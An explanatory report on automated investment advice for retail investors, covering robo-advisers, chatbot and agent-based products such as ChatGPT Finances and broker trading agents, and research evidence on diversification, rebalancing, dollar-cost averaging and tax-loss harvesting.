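# AI Financial Advisers for Retail Investors: Risks of Automated Portfolio Advice and Evidence on Outcomes

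## How automated investment advice works

Automated investment advice is guidance on saving and investing that software produces for an individual, with little or no human work on each case. Robo-advisers use fixed rules to turn answers to a short questionnaire into a portfolio, which they usually manage automatically. Betterment and Wealthfront, both founded in the United States in 2008, were among the first, and large brokers later built their own. Chatbot advisers are a newer form that runs on large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from text and produce written answers to written requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini act as chatbot advisers whenever someone asks them where to put their savings, whether or not their makers intended that use.

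The customers are retail investors, meaning private people who invest their own money. Many of them have no human adviser and may find it hard to get one. Roberts (2026), in *Should you trust AI to manage your money?*, reports that 53 million US adults work with a financial adviser or planner. The article also cites a McKinsey consultant who expects a shortage of advisers because fewer people are entering the profession and those who stay increasingly focus on the wealthiest clients.

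### Where retail investors lose money

Some investors own too few assets. If one company's share price halves, a person with five equal holdings loses 10% of the portfolio, while a person with 500 loses 0.1%. Economists call the risk specific to single holdings idiosyncratic risk, and diversification removes it. Under standard finance theory, investors have no reason to expect a higher return for bearing this risk, since others can get rid of it so cheaply.

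Fees reduce an investor's wealth gradually. If $20,000 earns 5% a year before costs for 30 years, it grows to about $80,000 with a yearly fee of 0.25% and about $65,000 with a fee of 1%. The loss from holding idle cash is easier to overlook. At 3% inflation, $10,000 in an account that pays no interest will buy about $7,400 worth of today's goods after ten years.

Investors can also lose money through poor timing. A fund that falls 20% and then rises 25% is back where it started, but someone who sells at the bottom and buys again after the recovery is still down 20%. An investor who does this every few years can get poor returns even from excellent funds.

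An investor can avoid most of this without an adviser by buying one cheap index fund, which holds the shares or bonds of a whole market index, and leaving it alone. This is a demanding standard for automated advice. A service may compare very well with a neglected savings account or a handful of favourite stocks but add little for someone who already owns the index fund.

### A robo-adviser, step by step

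Take an invented client, aged 35, with $20,000 to invest for retirement in an ordinary taxable account.

A new client first fills in a questionnaire about their age, income, savings, goal and time horizon, and usually about how they would react to a sharp loss. The answers bear on both risk tolerance and risk capacity. Risk tolerance is how much risk a client says they are willing to take, so someone who reports that they would stay calm through a 30% fall has a high tolerance. Risk capacity is how much loss the client's income, savings and time horizon allow them to bear. If that same person needs the money for a house deposit next spring, their capacity is low. A service that simply averages the two could give this person a medium-risk portfolio when they need a very safe one. A careful design gives more weight to the lower of the two.

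The software converts the answers into a risk score and uses it to choose from a small set of model portfolios. Sam Nordstrom, a product manager at the US broker Robinhood, told Roberts that earlier tools assigned customers to one of 20 or so baskets of ETFs (exchange-traded funds, which trade on an exchange like shares and often track an index). Two people with the same answers therefore get the same portfolio, and the firm can list in advance every portfolio it might recommend. However, the system ignores anything the questionnaire leaves out. Nordstrom gave the examples of a customer whose wealth is mostly in stock options and one who plans to buy a home.

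Say the client's score leads to an equity share (the percentage of the portfolio in stocks) of 70%. The service buys $14,000 of stock funds and $6,000 of bond funds. When she adds money each month, it buys whichever fund has fallen below its target. Regular saving resembles dollar-cost averaging, which means investing a sum in equal instalments over time instead of all at once. But a monthly saver invests money as it arrives, whereas someone using dollar-cost averaging already has the whole sum and holds part of it back.

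Price changes then move the portfolio away from its target. If stocks rise 30% and bonds stay flat, she owns $18,200 of stocks in a portfolio of $24,200, or about 75%. The service rebalances by selling $1,260 of stock funds and buying bonds with the proceeds, which restores the 70% share. Many services rebalance only once the drift passes a threshold, because sales can trigger tax. She does not need to decide anything, or even notice. This may be the service's most useful feature, since rebalancing means selling what has just done well, which people find hard.

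Some US services also offer tax-loss harvesting, which means selling a holding at a loss to cut tax now and buying a similar one to stay invested. Suppose $5,000 of the client's stock money is in an international fund that falls to $4,000. The software sells it, records a $1,000 loss and buys a comparable fund. If she has a $1,000 gain elsewhere, taxed at 15%, she saves $150 this year. But because the replacement fund cost only $4,000, her taxable gain when she sells it will be $1,000 larger, so much of the benefit is a delay in tax. The software also has to avoid triggering the wash sale rule, which delays an investor's claim to the loss if they buy the same or a nearly identical security within 30 days before or after the sale.

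Robo-advisers charge a percentage of the account each year. A common US rate is 0.25%, or $50 a year on a $20,000 account, and clients also pay the funds' own costs. Hybrid robo-advisers, which also let clients talk to a human adviser, usually charge more or require a larger balance. The human adviser can deal with what the questionnaire missed and can talk a frightened client out of selling.

### Asking a chatbot instead

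An LLM chatbot writes its advice a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment according to probabilities it learned in training. It has no list of model portfolios and no fixed rule for turning a client's circumstances into a percentage to hold in stocks, so the same person can ask twice and get two different portfolios. Wording can matter too, since the same 35-year-old might say "I hate losing money" or "I want my savings to grow" and get a different reply to each. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the advice may also change without the user knowing why.

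A user can tell a chatbot about stock options, a planned house purchase, a loan from a parent or an impending divorce, none of which fits a form with ten questions. They can also ask why bonds belong in the portfolio and keep asking until they understand the answer. But a robo-adviser requires the client to answer every question before it continues, while a chatbot will often recommend a portfolio after a single sentence. The chatbot's user therefore has to know which facts to mention, and people who need advice often don't know which ones matter.

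The largest practical difference between chatbots and automatic investment services is who carries out the advice. Most chatbots cannot trade, so the user must open the account, buy the funds and come back to rebalance. If the user never buys the funds, the cash stays idle even if the advice was good. An automatic service also offers some protection against panic selling, which a chatbot does not.

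### ChatGPT's Finances feature

The most prominent product of this kind in late 2026 is Finances, a part of ChatGPT that works with a user's own accounts. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial plans. That figure covers all money questions and does not measure how many people acted on the answers, but robo-advisers operate on a much smaller scale.

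OpenAI launched Finances on May 15, 2026 for US subscribers to Pro, its most expensive personal plan, and extended it to the cheaper Plus plan on June 25. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI added credit scores in September and began opening Finances to Free and Go users in the US on October 2.

A user links accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions. ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts, and show how a portfolio is divided among stocks, bonds, funds, cash and cryptocurrency. It cannot see full account numbers or make changes to the accounts. The user can also mention a goal, such as buying a car early next year, and ChatGPT can store it for later conversations. Stored goals supply some of the information the questionnaire collects, but the user decides what to mention. The account data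 can also be incomplete, because some institutions share balances but not the underlying holdings.

OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT* says the feature cannot make trades, transfers or changes to retirement contributions. It also says ChatGPT is not a fiduciary or a registered investment adviser, and at launch the company called the product "not a replacement for professional financial advice." However, the page also offers help with topics on which a human adviser would spend many meetings. Its sample questions include how much cash to keep in a checking account and how to pay down credit card debt, and it lists higher retirement contributions and better returns on idle cash among the topics ChatGPT can help with.

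OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals on an internal benchmark of difficult personal finance tasks. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model in Finances at launch, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. The score combines the experts' grades for response quality with a measure of accuracy, so 79 does not mean that 79% of answers were right. The results are also hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no score for human advisers on the same tasks and no separate result for portfolio questions. Since October, ChatGPT's ordinary chats have also run on newer models that the May scores do not cover: GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go users and GPT-6 Sol for Plus and Pro users.

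OpenAI's launch example shows the strengths and weaknesses more concretely. Asked for a plan to save a little more, ChatGPT without account access offers generic tips, such as cooking at home on weeknights. With access, it reviews a user's spending from February 1 to May 9 and sets a monthly limit for each category, which is far more useful. But the arithmetic is shaky. Dining came to about $1,620 over those 98 days, or roughly $500 a month, so the proposed $450 cap would save about $50 a month, not the $200 in the plan. Keeping to every cap would save between $240 and $350 a month in total, compared with the plan's $705. This is a single example, and it involves a budget rather than a portfolio. But it appeared in the company's own showcase, and a reader who trusted the fluent explanation would have had little reason to check the figures.

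### Chatbots that can trade

Anthropic followed on November 5 with a test version of Claude Personal Finance for paying US subscribers. *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a similar read-only link through Plaid, which covers up to two years of transactions and cannot move or invest money. Unlike OpenAI's product, it does not let Claude see investment holdings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers*, 2026), so it adds little to an ordinary chat for portfolio advice.

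Some brokers now let an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, place trades itself. In May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents to a separate account, where an agent can use only the money the customer deposits (Robinhood, 2026). One use it suggested was having an agent check a long-term investor's portfolio for concentration and then rebalance it. Robo-advisers routinely do this too, but they follow fixed rules. The September version needed no technical skill. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Robinhood was offering it to all of its roughly 29 million customers, who choose an OpenAI or Anthropic model and give instructions in plain English. Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time and choose whether it must ask before each trade.

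By then, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents under the earlier version, and agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform, or up to 200 per account. Either the count includes much more than completed trades, or these customers trade far more than a retirement plan needs.

Interactive Brokers, a broker popular with active traders, started more cautiously. When it linked its accounts to Claude in June, Claude could draft an order but the client had to approve it, and this is still the standard arrangement (Interactive Brokers, 2026). Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* describes a newer option, Autonomous Trading, in which the AI trades without asking, inside a partition of the account that the client funds with cash. The AI cannot short sell or borrow to invest there. To qualify, a client must first complete at least ten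 trades over two weeks while approving each order, which shows that they can operate the tool but does not test whether they can afford the losses.

At Public, another US broker, the client describes a set of recurring trades in ordinary language and confirms them once, and the software repeats them without further warning until someone stops it. According to Public's *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure*, the system's output does not account for the client's goals, risk aversion or other circumstances. In ChatGPT, Finances cannot trade, but OpenAI lists a separate plugin, Alpaca Live, that can submit an order to buy shares. In the sample prompt, the user tells ChatGPT to restate the order and ask for confirmation first, so in that example the safeguard depends on the user remembering to request it.

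More traditional products are still available. Robinhood also sells Strategies, which Roberts describes as an AI tool guided by human advisers, with 250,000 customers who pay about $250 a year on average. Freya, a chatbot from the fund company Fidelity, answers personal finance questions with the clear disclaimer that its responses are not advice.

### What an adviser owes the client

That disclaimer is common across the market because firms that give "advice" take on obligations. One is suitability, which means the advice must fit the client's goals, finances, time horizon and willingness to take risk. An all-stock portfolio may be suitable for a 30-year-old's pension but unsuitable for a 64-year-old who will live on the money next year. Public leaves this judgment entirely to the customer, although matching a portfolio to a person is a robo-adviser's main function.

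Fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in the client's best interest and to deal openly with conflicts of interest, where the adviser gains from a choice that is worse for the client. If two funds track the same index and one costs 0.05% a year and the other 0.60%, a fiduciary cannot steer the client into the more expensive one to earn a commission. Software does not remove such conflicts, because a firm chooses which funds to offer and which partners appear in the chat. For example, OpenAI plans to let users go from a credit card recommendation to an application inside ChatGPT, with partners such as the software company Intuit.

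Robinhood maintains that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that a customer who follows one is in much the same position as someone who asked the internet or a friend. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (Debevoise, 2025) argues that existing US rules squarely apply to such products, and that some may have to register as brokers or advisers depending on how they work. In June 2026, two members of Congress (Foster and Sherman, 2026) asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes what a broker owes them.

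### How to tell whether the advice is any good

A high return is weak evidence of good advice, because an adviser can often get one in a good year by taking more risk. Researchers therefore often use the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that return. If safe government bills pay 3%, a portfolio that returns 8% with a volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. A portfolio that returns 9% with a volatility of 15% earns more, but its ratio is only 0.4 because it takes much more risk. The ratio doesn't account for the client's circumstances, so a portfolio with a high ratio can still be wrong for somebody who needs the cash in six months.

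Theory and historical simulation can show what a rule such as rebalancing or tax-loss harvesting would have earned under stated assumptions about returns and taxes, but not whether real people would have stuck to it. Account records can show what people actually did, and researchers have used them to compare robo-adviser customers before and after they joined. These comparisons can be distorted by the selection effect, a difference in outcomes that arises because people who choose a service already differ from those who do not. For example, someone who signs up in the month they finally decide to sort out their finances might have improved anyway. A natural experiment avoids much of this problem by using an outside change in place of random assignment. If a firm lowers its minimum deposit, for instance, some people gain access for reasons unrelated to their motivation.

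Chatbot advice is harder to trace because a person can get it in one app and buy the funds in another. Linked accounts like those in Finances might eventually supply the missing records. For now, researchers rely on audits and experiments. In an audit, they give a chatbot controlled client profiles and compare its answers, which measures the advice but not whether people would follow it. In an experiment, volunteers receive advice and then make choices over an hour or so, often with small or imaginary sums, so the results don't show what they will have saved after ten years.

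Enforcement records and surveys cover some of what the other methods miss. Regulators' cases document particular failures in detail, including conflicts of interest that no simulation would reveal, but they can't show how common such failures are. Surveys reach many ordinary users but depend on what those users remember and are willing to admit.

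## Diversification and dollar-cost averaging in theory and historical simulation

### How much to hold in stocks

Robo-advisers typically build their model portfolios with mean-variance optimisation, a method that weighs expected return against volatility, according to CXO Advisory's *Robo-advising Primer*, which summarises a 2019 review by Francesco D'Acunto and Alberto Rossi. If the only choices are a stock fund and safe government bills, the method reduces to a short formula. The economist Robert Merton showed in 1969 that, under standard assumptions, an investor should hold:

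equity share = expected excess return ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

The excess return is what stocks earn above the safe rate, and variance is the square of volatility. Risk aversion measures how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. An investor with a risk aversion of 3 would pay about 1.5% of their wealth to avoid a coin toss that raises or lowers their wealth by 10%, and one with a risk aversion of 5 would pay about 2.5%.

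If stocks have an expected excess return of 5% and a volatility of 18% (a variance of 0.0324), the share in stocks at a risk aversion of 3 is 0.05 ÷ (3 × 0.0324), or about 51%. At a risk aversion of 5, it is about 31%. The invented client's 70% share corresponds to a risk aversion of about 2.2.

Nobody knows these inputs exactly, and the expected return is the hardest to estimate. With a volatility of 18%, even a century of data leaves a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. An estimate of 5% is therefore compatible with a true figure from 1.5% to 8.5%, which at a risk aversion of 3 implies an equity share from 15% to 87%. Risk aversion is also hard to measure with a questionnaire. Finlay and Zorn (2023), in *Cost averaging*, a study for the fund company Vanguard, assign a value of 3 to an "adventurous" investor, but many people would expect such an investor to hold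 far more than the 51% in stocks that this value implies at a 5% expected return.

The formula also leaves out the time horizon, although robo-advisers ask every client about it. Sato (2026) explains why in *A Clarifying Note on Long-Horizon Investment and Dollar-Cost Averaging*. If each year's return is independent of the last, the variance of the total return grows in proportion to time, while the average return per year becomes more predictable. Over 25 years at 18% annual volatility, the uncertainty in the yearly average falls to 3.6 percentage points, but the uncertainty in the total grows fivefold, and retirement spending depends on the total. Young workers still have good reasons to hold more stocks. For example, they have more risk capacity because decades of future wages can make up for a loss.

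Moderate errors in the equity share do little harm. For an investor with a risk aversion of 3 and the inputs above, being 10 percentage points away from the ideal share is about as bad as losing 0.05% a year for certain, and being 20 points away is about as bad as losing 0.2%.

Poor diversification costs much more. If shares each have a volatility of 40% and the same expected return as the market, and their company-specific movements are independent, five equal holdings have a volatility of about 24%, compared with 18% for the whole market. For the same investor with 51% in stocks, this extra risk is like losing 1% a year. Paying a 1% fee instead of 0.25% costs another 0.75%, whatever the market does. An adviser can improve diversification and reduce fees without forecasting returns, so these gains are safer than any that depend on finding the perfect equity share. Rossi and Utkus (2020),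 in *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, found that one large US hybrid robo-adviser moved its clients from individual shares and active funds towards low-cost index funds.

### What rebalancing adds

Past prices do not appear in Merton's formula, so a rise in the market is no reason to hold a larger share of stocks. The investor should sell some stocks after a rise and buy some after a fall, though this doesn't reliably raise returns. For example, an investor might start with $100 split equally between stocks and cash. If stocks double and then halve, the investor ends with $112.50 by rebalancing in between and $100 by doing nothing. If stocks double twice, the investor ends with $225 by rebalancing in between and $250 by doing nothing.

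Knight and Mandell (1993), in *Nobody Gains from Dollar Cost Averaging*, compared rebalancing a portfolio with setting the right mix once and leaving it alone. In simulated markets with a 5% excess return and 20% volatility, rebalancing was worth less than 0.1% a year for every target equity share they tried from 10% to 90%, over two to ten years. Across 240 overlapping ten-year periods between 1962 and 1992, a half-and-half portfolio returned an average of 8.37% a year with monthly rebalancing and 8.28% without, before trading costs. The gap was not statistically significant.

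The main benefit of automatic rebalancing is therefore that it keeps the client's risk near the level they agreed to. Investors who would otherwise buy extra stocks after every rise could benefit more, but these simulations don't model that behavior.

### A backtest on real brokerage accounts

*Artificial Intelligence Alter Egos* (D'Hondt, De Winne and colleagues, 2019) compared automated strategies with real people's choices, using trading records from a Belgian online broker for January 2003 to March 2012. The 20,622 customers with enough usable data were badly diversified, and the median customer held three stocks.

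For each customer, the researchers simulated a robot that could hold cash or any share or ETF the customer had held in the previous two years. It reset its portfolio every quarter and could not bet on falling prices. One strategy put equal amounts in every holding. Another applied mean-variance optimisation to the past two years of returns and volatility. The most complex versions used machine learning to forecast returns from market and economic data, with either a simple or a refined estimate of risk.

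The table gives the gap between the robot's return and the customer's, in percentage points a year before costs.

| Strategy | Median gap, shares only | Median gap, shares and ETFs | Middle half of customers, shares and ETFs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | −0.67 | −0.54 | −13.7 to +12.0 |
| Simple mean-variance | −0.08 | +0.58 | −12.7 to +13.2 |
| Machine learning, simple risk estimate | +2.93 | +3.37 | −10.2 to +17.2 |
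| Machine learning, refined risk estimate | +2.78 | +2.96 | −10.5 to +17.1 |

Simple mean-variance optimisation barely helped the median customer, and the ranges were so wide that any one person was almost as likely to do worse with it as better. The machine-learning robots did better, but their advantage came from the financial crisis. Between December 2007 and June 2009, the median customer lost 29% a year while the median robot held cash and lost nothing. Before the crisis, the median customer earned 9.3% a year against the robot's 4.2%, and customers were ahead again afterwards. A real client would have had to stay with an underperforming service for almost five years before seeing the benefit, and a backtest can't show how many would have done so.

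The comparison also leaves out trading costs on both sides. D'Hondt and colleagues consider this conservative because the robots traded only once a quarter. LeCompte disagrees in *Investors vs. Matched Robo-investors*, since a robot may have to trade many holdings each time. A robot that adjusted ten holdings every quarter would make 40 trades a year, while the median customer made about two a month. A typical robo-adviser fee of 0.25% would take almost half of the 0.58-point gain from the simple strategy. LeCompte adds that testing several strategies on the same historical period overstates the performance of whichever one does best.

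The result also depends on the benchmark. The machine-learning robot trailed an S&P 500 index fund by a median of 6.2 points a year but beat a Belgian index fund by 3.9 points. The robots could only rearrange shares and funds that customers had already picked, so the test provides little evidence about the broad index portfolios that robo-advisers usually sell. When D'Hondt and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2020, they changed its subtitle from "Who benefits from robo-investing?" to "Who might benefit from robo-investing?", which describes the evidence better.

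### The case against dollar-cost averaging

Suppose someone inherits $12,000 and wants to put all of it in stocks. Many brokers and advisers would suggest investing $1,000 a month for a year. According to Knight and Mandell, the two main reasons brokers gave were that this avoids investing everything just before a fall and that it buys more shares when they are cheap.

Constantinides (1979), in *A Note on the Suboptimality of Dollar-Cost Averaging as an Investment Policy*, disputed the idea that instalments protect people from buying at temporarily inflated prices. He argued that the form in which the money arrives should not affect how much to hold in stocks: "Both investors face the same prospects irrespective of the composition of their endowment" (quoted in Consumerist's *What Is Dollar-Cost Averaging And Why Is It Bunk?*, 2007). If it is too risky for the heir to move $12,000 from cash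 into an index fund in one day, it would also be too risky to inherit $12,000 already in the fund and keep it. The heir should then sell the fund and buy it back over a year, which hardly anyone would recommend. A fixed schedule also prevents investors from responding to anything they learn along the way.

The claim that dollar-cost averaging buys more shares when they are cheap is true but misleading. Spending equal amounts at changing prices always gives an average cost below the average price, even when investing everything at once would have done better. For example, if $100 buys shares at $10 and another $100 buys them at $20, the investor gets 15 shares at an average cost of $13.33, which is below the average price of $15. Investing the whole $200 at the start would have bought 20 shares.

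The expected cost of waiting is $275. The investor has $1,000 in stocks in the first month, $2,000 in the second and $12,000 only in the twelfth, so the average over the year is $6,500, or 54% of the money. The other $5,500 does not earn the 5% excess return.

In exchange, the investor takes less risk during the year. But there is a better way to do that, which is to put $6,500 in stocks on the first day and keep the rest in cash. This has the same average exposure and the same expected gain. Sato shows that with *n* equal instalments, dollar-cost averaging has a variance that is higher by a fraction of (*n* − 1) ÷ 3(*n* + 1). For twelve instalments that is 28%, and it approaches a third as the number grows. The reason is that the instalments leave the investor with very little riding on the first month and a great deal riding on the last. At 18% volatility, and ignoring compounding, the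 options for the $12,000 look like this:

| Method | Average amount in stocks | Expected gain over cash | Standard deviation after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | $12,000 | $600 | $2,160 |
| Twelve instalments | $6,500 | $325 | $1,325 |
| Constant 54% in stocks | $6,500 | $325 | $1,170 |

These differences are fairly small compared with normal market swings, and Sato calls dollar-cost averaging "suboptimal but far from pathological." A shorter schedule would cost even less, about $50 for three monthly instalments.

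Some papers defend dollar-cost averaging. Kuvvet, in *Dollar-Cost Averaging*, finds that instalments lower risk and can be the best choice at some levels of risk aversion. Instalments are less risky than a lump sum, but investors can reduce risk more efficiently by keeping a smaller share of their money in stocks throughout. Brennan, Li and Torous (2005), in *Dollar Cost Averaging*, found that instalments helped investors who were adding individual stocks to an existing portfolio, because prices that had moved sharply tended to reverse somewhat. The effect was too weak to justify building a whole portfolio that way.

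### Lump sums in the historical record

Vanguard has published the best-known comparisons of lump-sum investing and dollar-cost averaging. In its 2012 study of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, lump sums outperformed instalments about two-thirds of the time, even after adjusting for their higher volatility (BenefitsPRO, 2012). Of Dollars and Data's *How to Invest a Lump Sum* cites a 2016 Vanguard paper in which lump sums beat twelve-month schedules 68% of the time. Morningstar's *Dollar cost averaging vs lump sum investing* reports that instalments did better in about a third of cases, mostly during market downturns.

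The 2023 study by Finlay and Zorn is the most detailed. They used global stock returns from 1976 to 2022 to compare investing a lump sum immediately with investing it in three monthly instalments. The lump sum produced more wealth after one year 68% of the time. Across individual markets, this rate ranged from 62% in emerging markets to 68% in the United Kingdom. With six instalments instead of three, the lump sum came out ahead more often in the United States (74%, up from 66%) but slightly less often in Europe.

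Finlay and Zorn's main comparison assumes that the waiting cash earns nothing, which favours the lump sum. When they added interest at the US Treasury bill rate, the lump sum's win rate fell only to 65%. A more serious limitation is that all of these studies use many of the same markets and decades, so they do not independently confirm one another. Lump sums won mainly because stocks usually beat cash in this period, and the win rate would be lower after a long stretch of poor returns.

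A win rate also doesn't measure the size of the wins and losses. In Finlay and Zorn's data, a $100,000 lump sum in stocks grew to a median of $111,940, about $2,400 more than the $109,580 for instalments. In the worst 5% of years, the lump sum fell to $82,947 or less, while the cutoff for instalments was about $3,000 higher, at $85,906.

### Regret and staying invested

The more persuasive defence of dollar-cost averaging is psychological. Avantis Investors' *Why Dollar Cost-Averaging Can Be a Wise Strategy for Regret-Averse Investors* rejects the claims about higher returns and lower risk but still supports the method for people who would bitterly regret buying just before a crash. Bernstein's *Dollar-Cost Averaging* argues that such bad luck might put someone off investing altogether.

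Finlay and Zorn used a model of investors' preferences to compare investing in instalments with investing a lump sum. They gave investors a risk aversion of 3, 6 or 10, with or without an extra penalty for losses. Without the penalty, only the most cautious investor preferred instalments, and the advantage was worth 0.05% of the amount invested. With the penalty, the investor with a risk aversion of 6 also preferred instalments, by an even smaller margin.

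With the loss penalty, the most cautious investor valued both methods less than keeping the cash, since the instalments felt like a certain loss of 1.3% and the lump sum like a loss of 1.6%. The study's standard simulated portfolio had 60% in stocks, while the formula at the start of this section gives someone with a risk aversion of 10 only about 15%. An investor this frightened of the portfolio probably needs a different portfolio rather than a slower way to buy this one.

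A stronger argument for instalments is that they may help investors stay invested. Suppose a lump-sum investor would respond to an early crash by selling and staying in cash for five years. With $12,000 and a 5% annual excess return, this would cost about $3,000. Twelve instalments, which cost $275, are worth it if they reduce the chance of selling by more than nine percentage points. For three instalments, the break-even reduction is less than two points.

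However, the historical figures give some reason to doubt that a short schedule would make much difference. In Finlay and Zorn's worst 5% of years, the loss was at least 14% with a schedule and at least 17% without one, and many people who would panic at a 17% loss would presumably also panic at a 14% loss. A crash just after the last instalment would affect the whole investment. An investor can also stop halfway through when prices fall, which defeats the purpose, so an automatic schedule is likely to work better than a chatbot's suggestion that the user must carry out each month. Investors may also regret spreading out their purchases, because on past evidence most who did so would have been richer if they hadn't.

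None of these studies observed whether instalments keep real people in the market. The method still has one clear use, for people who would otherwise leave the money in cash. Finlay and Zorn found that instalments beat cash 69% of the time, and they recommend a short schedule, such as three months, for those who can't face investing everything at once.

### Investing wages as they arrive

Almost none of the criticism above applies to monthly contributions from wages, since a worker who saves $1,000 a month has no lump sum to hold back. Knight and Mandell treat such contributions as a form of buying and holding, with the added benefit of encouraging a habit of saving.

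The reasoning that favours lump sums also favours investing each payment straight away. If the worker kept the $1,000 payments in cash and invested all $12,000 when the last one arrived, the expected cost would be $275, the same as the heir's cost of spreading an inheritance over the same months.

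## Tax-loss harvesting in theory and simulation

Unlike diversification and regular saving, tax-loss harvesting helps only in taxable accounts, because sales inside US retirement accounts, such as IRAs and 401(k)s, have no immediate tax consequences. Its value also depends heavily on facts outside the portfolio, such as the client's income and what else they sold that year.

### How the tax saving arises

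US investors owe tax on a gain when they sell. Gains on investments held for a year or less are short-term, and investors pay their income tax rate on them. Most people pay 0%, 15% or 20% on long-term gains. Losses first cancel gains of the same kind, then gains of the other kind. Investors can deduct up to $3,000 a year of any remaining loss from other income, such as wages, and carry the rest forward to later years.

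Suppose a client with a 24% income tax rate buys $10,000 of an international stock fund, and the holding falls to $8,000. The service sells it and immediately puts the $8,000 into a similar fund. The client made no other sales that year, so she deducts the $2,000 loss from her wages and saves $480. But for tax purposes she has now paid $8,000 for her investment instead of $10,000. When she eventually sells, her taxable gain will be $2,000 larger, which adds $300 of tax at a 15% rate. That leaves her $180 ahead before counting any return on the $480. If she invests the $480 at 7% a year for ten years and pays 15% tax on the growth, her total benefit is about $575.

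The benefit is smaller if she also sold another fund that year at a $2,000 long-term gain. The loss has to cancel that gain first, so it saves her only $300 in tax now, and she still owes an extra $300 later. Her net benefit is the return on the deferred $300, about $247 after ten years on the same assumptions.

Harvesting leaves some clients worse off. In 2026, a married couple with taxable income of up to $98,900 pays 0% on long-term gains. If they have a $2,000 gain, the harvested loss cancels a gain they would have owed no tax on. They then pay the extra $300 in tax if their income has risen out of the 0% bracket by the time they sell the replacement fund. If they had no gains in 2026, deducting the loss from wages taxed at 12% would save them $240, which is still less than $300.

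Khang, Paradise and Dickson (2020), in *Tax-loss harvesting*, a study for Vanguard, express the benefit as a formula:

benefit = *L* × (*t*₁ − *t*₂) + *L* × *t*₁ × *R* × (1 − *t*₂)

Here *L* is the loss the client can use, *t*₁ is the tax rate it saves now, *t*₂ is the rate on the later sale, and *R* is the total return on the reinvested saving. Of the first client's $575, $180 comes from the difference in rates and $395 from the return on the reinvested saving. For the couple with the 12% rate, the first term is negative, and they break even only if the $240 grows by about 29% before they sell. For investors whose rate is 0% today, no return is high enough to break even. Khang and colleagues note that such investors may do better by harvesting gains, which means selling investments that have risen in value while the tax is zero and buying them back, so that later gains are measured from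 a higher purchase price.

The later tax may also never be due. For tax purposes, heirs take over an investment at its market value on the date of death, and charities pay no tax when they sell donated shares. In either case, the client's $480 saving is permanent. But a client who sells everything soon after harvesting may gain nothing. In an example from a Wealthfront white paper (2026), an investor harvests a $10,000 loss, the replacement fund recovers, and the investor sells it before the end of the year. The $10,000 gain cancels the loss.

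### Wash sales

Investors who trigger the wash sale rule by buying replacement shares within 30 days of the sale can usually add the disallowed loss to the purchase price of the new shares and get the tax benefit when they sell them. The rule applies only to as many shares as the investor buys back, so someone who sells 1,000 shares and buys back 10 can still claim the loss on the other 990.

Within one account, software can avoid wash sales by tracking every deposit, dividend and rebalancing trade. But the wash-sale rule covers all of an investor's accounts, including retirement accounts, and their spouse's accounts too. Suppose the service sells a client's $8,000 fund holding at a $2,000 loss on June 10, and on June 20 her IRA at another broker automatically invests $1,000 in the same fund. About an eighth of the loss, or $250, is now a wash sale, and because the purchase was in an IRA,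 she loses that part of the deduction permanently. Neither company made a mistake, since neither could see the other's trades. If her husband had instead bought $8,000 of the fund in his own account that day, the entire loss would be a wash sale.

According to Betterment's *Tax Loss Harvesting Disclosure* (2026), the service cannot avoid wash sales involving accounts elsewhere, even if the client has linked those accounts to Betterment. The client has to watch for them. Wealthfront monitors the accounts it manages, including a spouse's if the couple link them. It reports that wash sales affect less than 0.01% of the dollars it trades on an average day, but that figure presumably leaves out wash sales caused by purchases it can't see. (In 2018, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the company over its advertising about this monitoring.)

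It is also unclear which funds are too similar to swap, because the rule applies to "substantially identical" securities and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has never defined that term for ETFs. Wealthfront avoids swapping two funds that follow the same index, but the returns of its main US stock fund and the replacement have a correlation above 99%. *Exchange-Traded Funds and the Wash Sale Loophole* (Dambra, Glover and colleagues, 2026) treats any pair with a correlation of at least 99% as nearly identical. It estimates that institutions with wealthy clients have swapped about $417 billion between such funds since 2001, including $106 billion in 2022. Although the practice is common, the IRS could still challenge it, and the clients would then owe the tax.

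### What simulations find

The best-known estimate comes from *An Empirical Evaluation of Tax-Loss Harvesting Alpha* (Chaudhuri, Burnham and Lo, 2020), which simulated a portfolio of the 500 largest US companies from July 1926 to June 2018. Each month, the strategy sold every holding that was below its purchase price, bought it back immediately and reinvested the tax saving. The paper compared the result with the same portfolio without harvesting, after subtracting the tax due on a final sale.

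In the main version, the investor pays 35% on short-term gains and 15% on long-term gains, adds 1% of the portfolio's value every month, and always has enough gains elsewhere to use the losses. Harvesting then added 1.08% a year. The gain shrank when Chaudhuri and colleagues changed these assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Main version | 1.08% |
| With trading costs | 0.95% |
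| Proceeds stay in cash for a month to avoid wash sales | 0.82% |
| No monthly deposits | 0.72% |
| Withdrawals of 1% a month | 0.57% |
| Same 35% tax rate on all gains | 0.53% |
| Same 20% tax rate on all gains | 0.32% |

The cash assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since a real service would immediately buy a similar investment. But several of the other rows can apply to the same person. If stopping deposits reduced the 0.32% in the last row by a third, as it did in the main version, the gain would be about 0.2% a year, less than a typical robo-adviser's fee.

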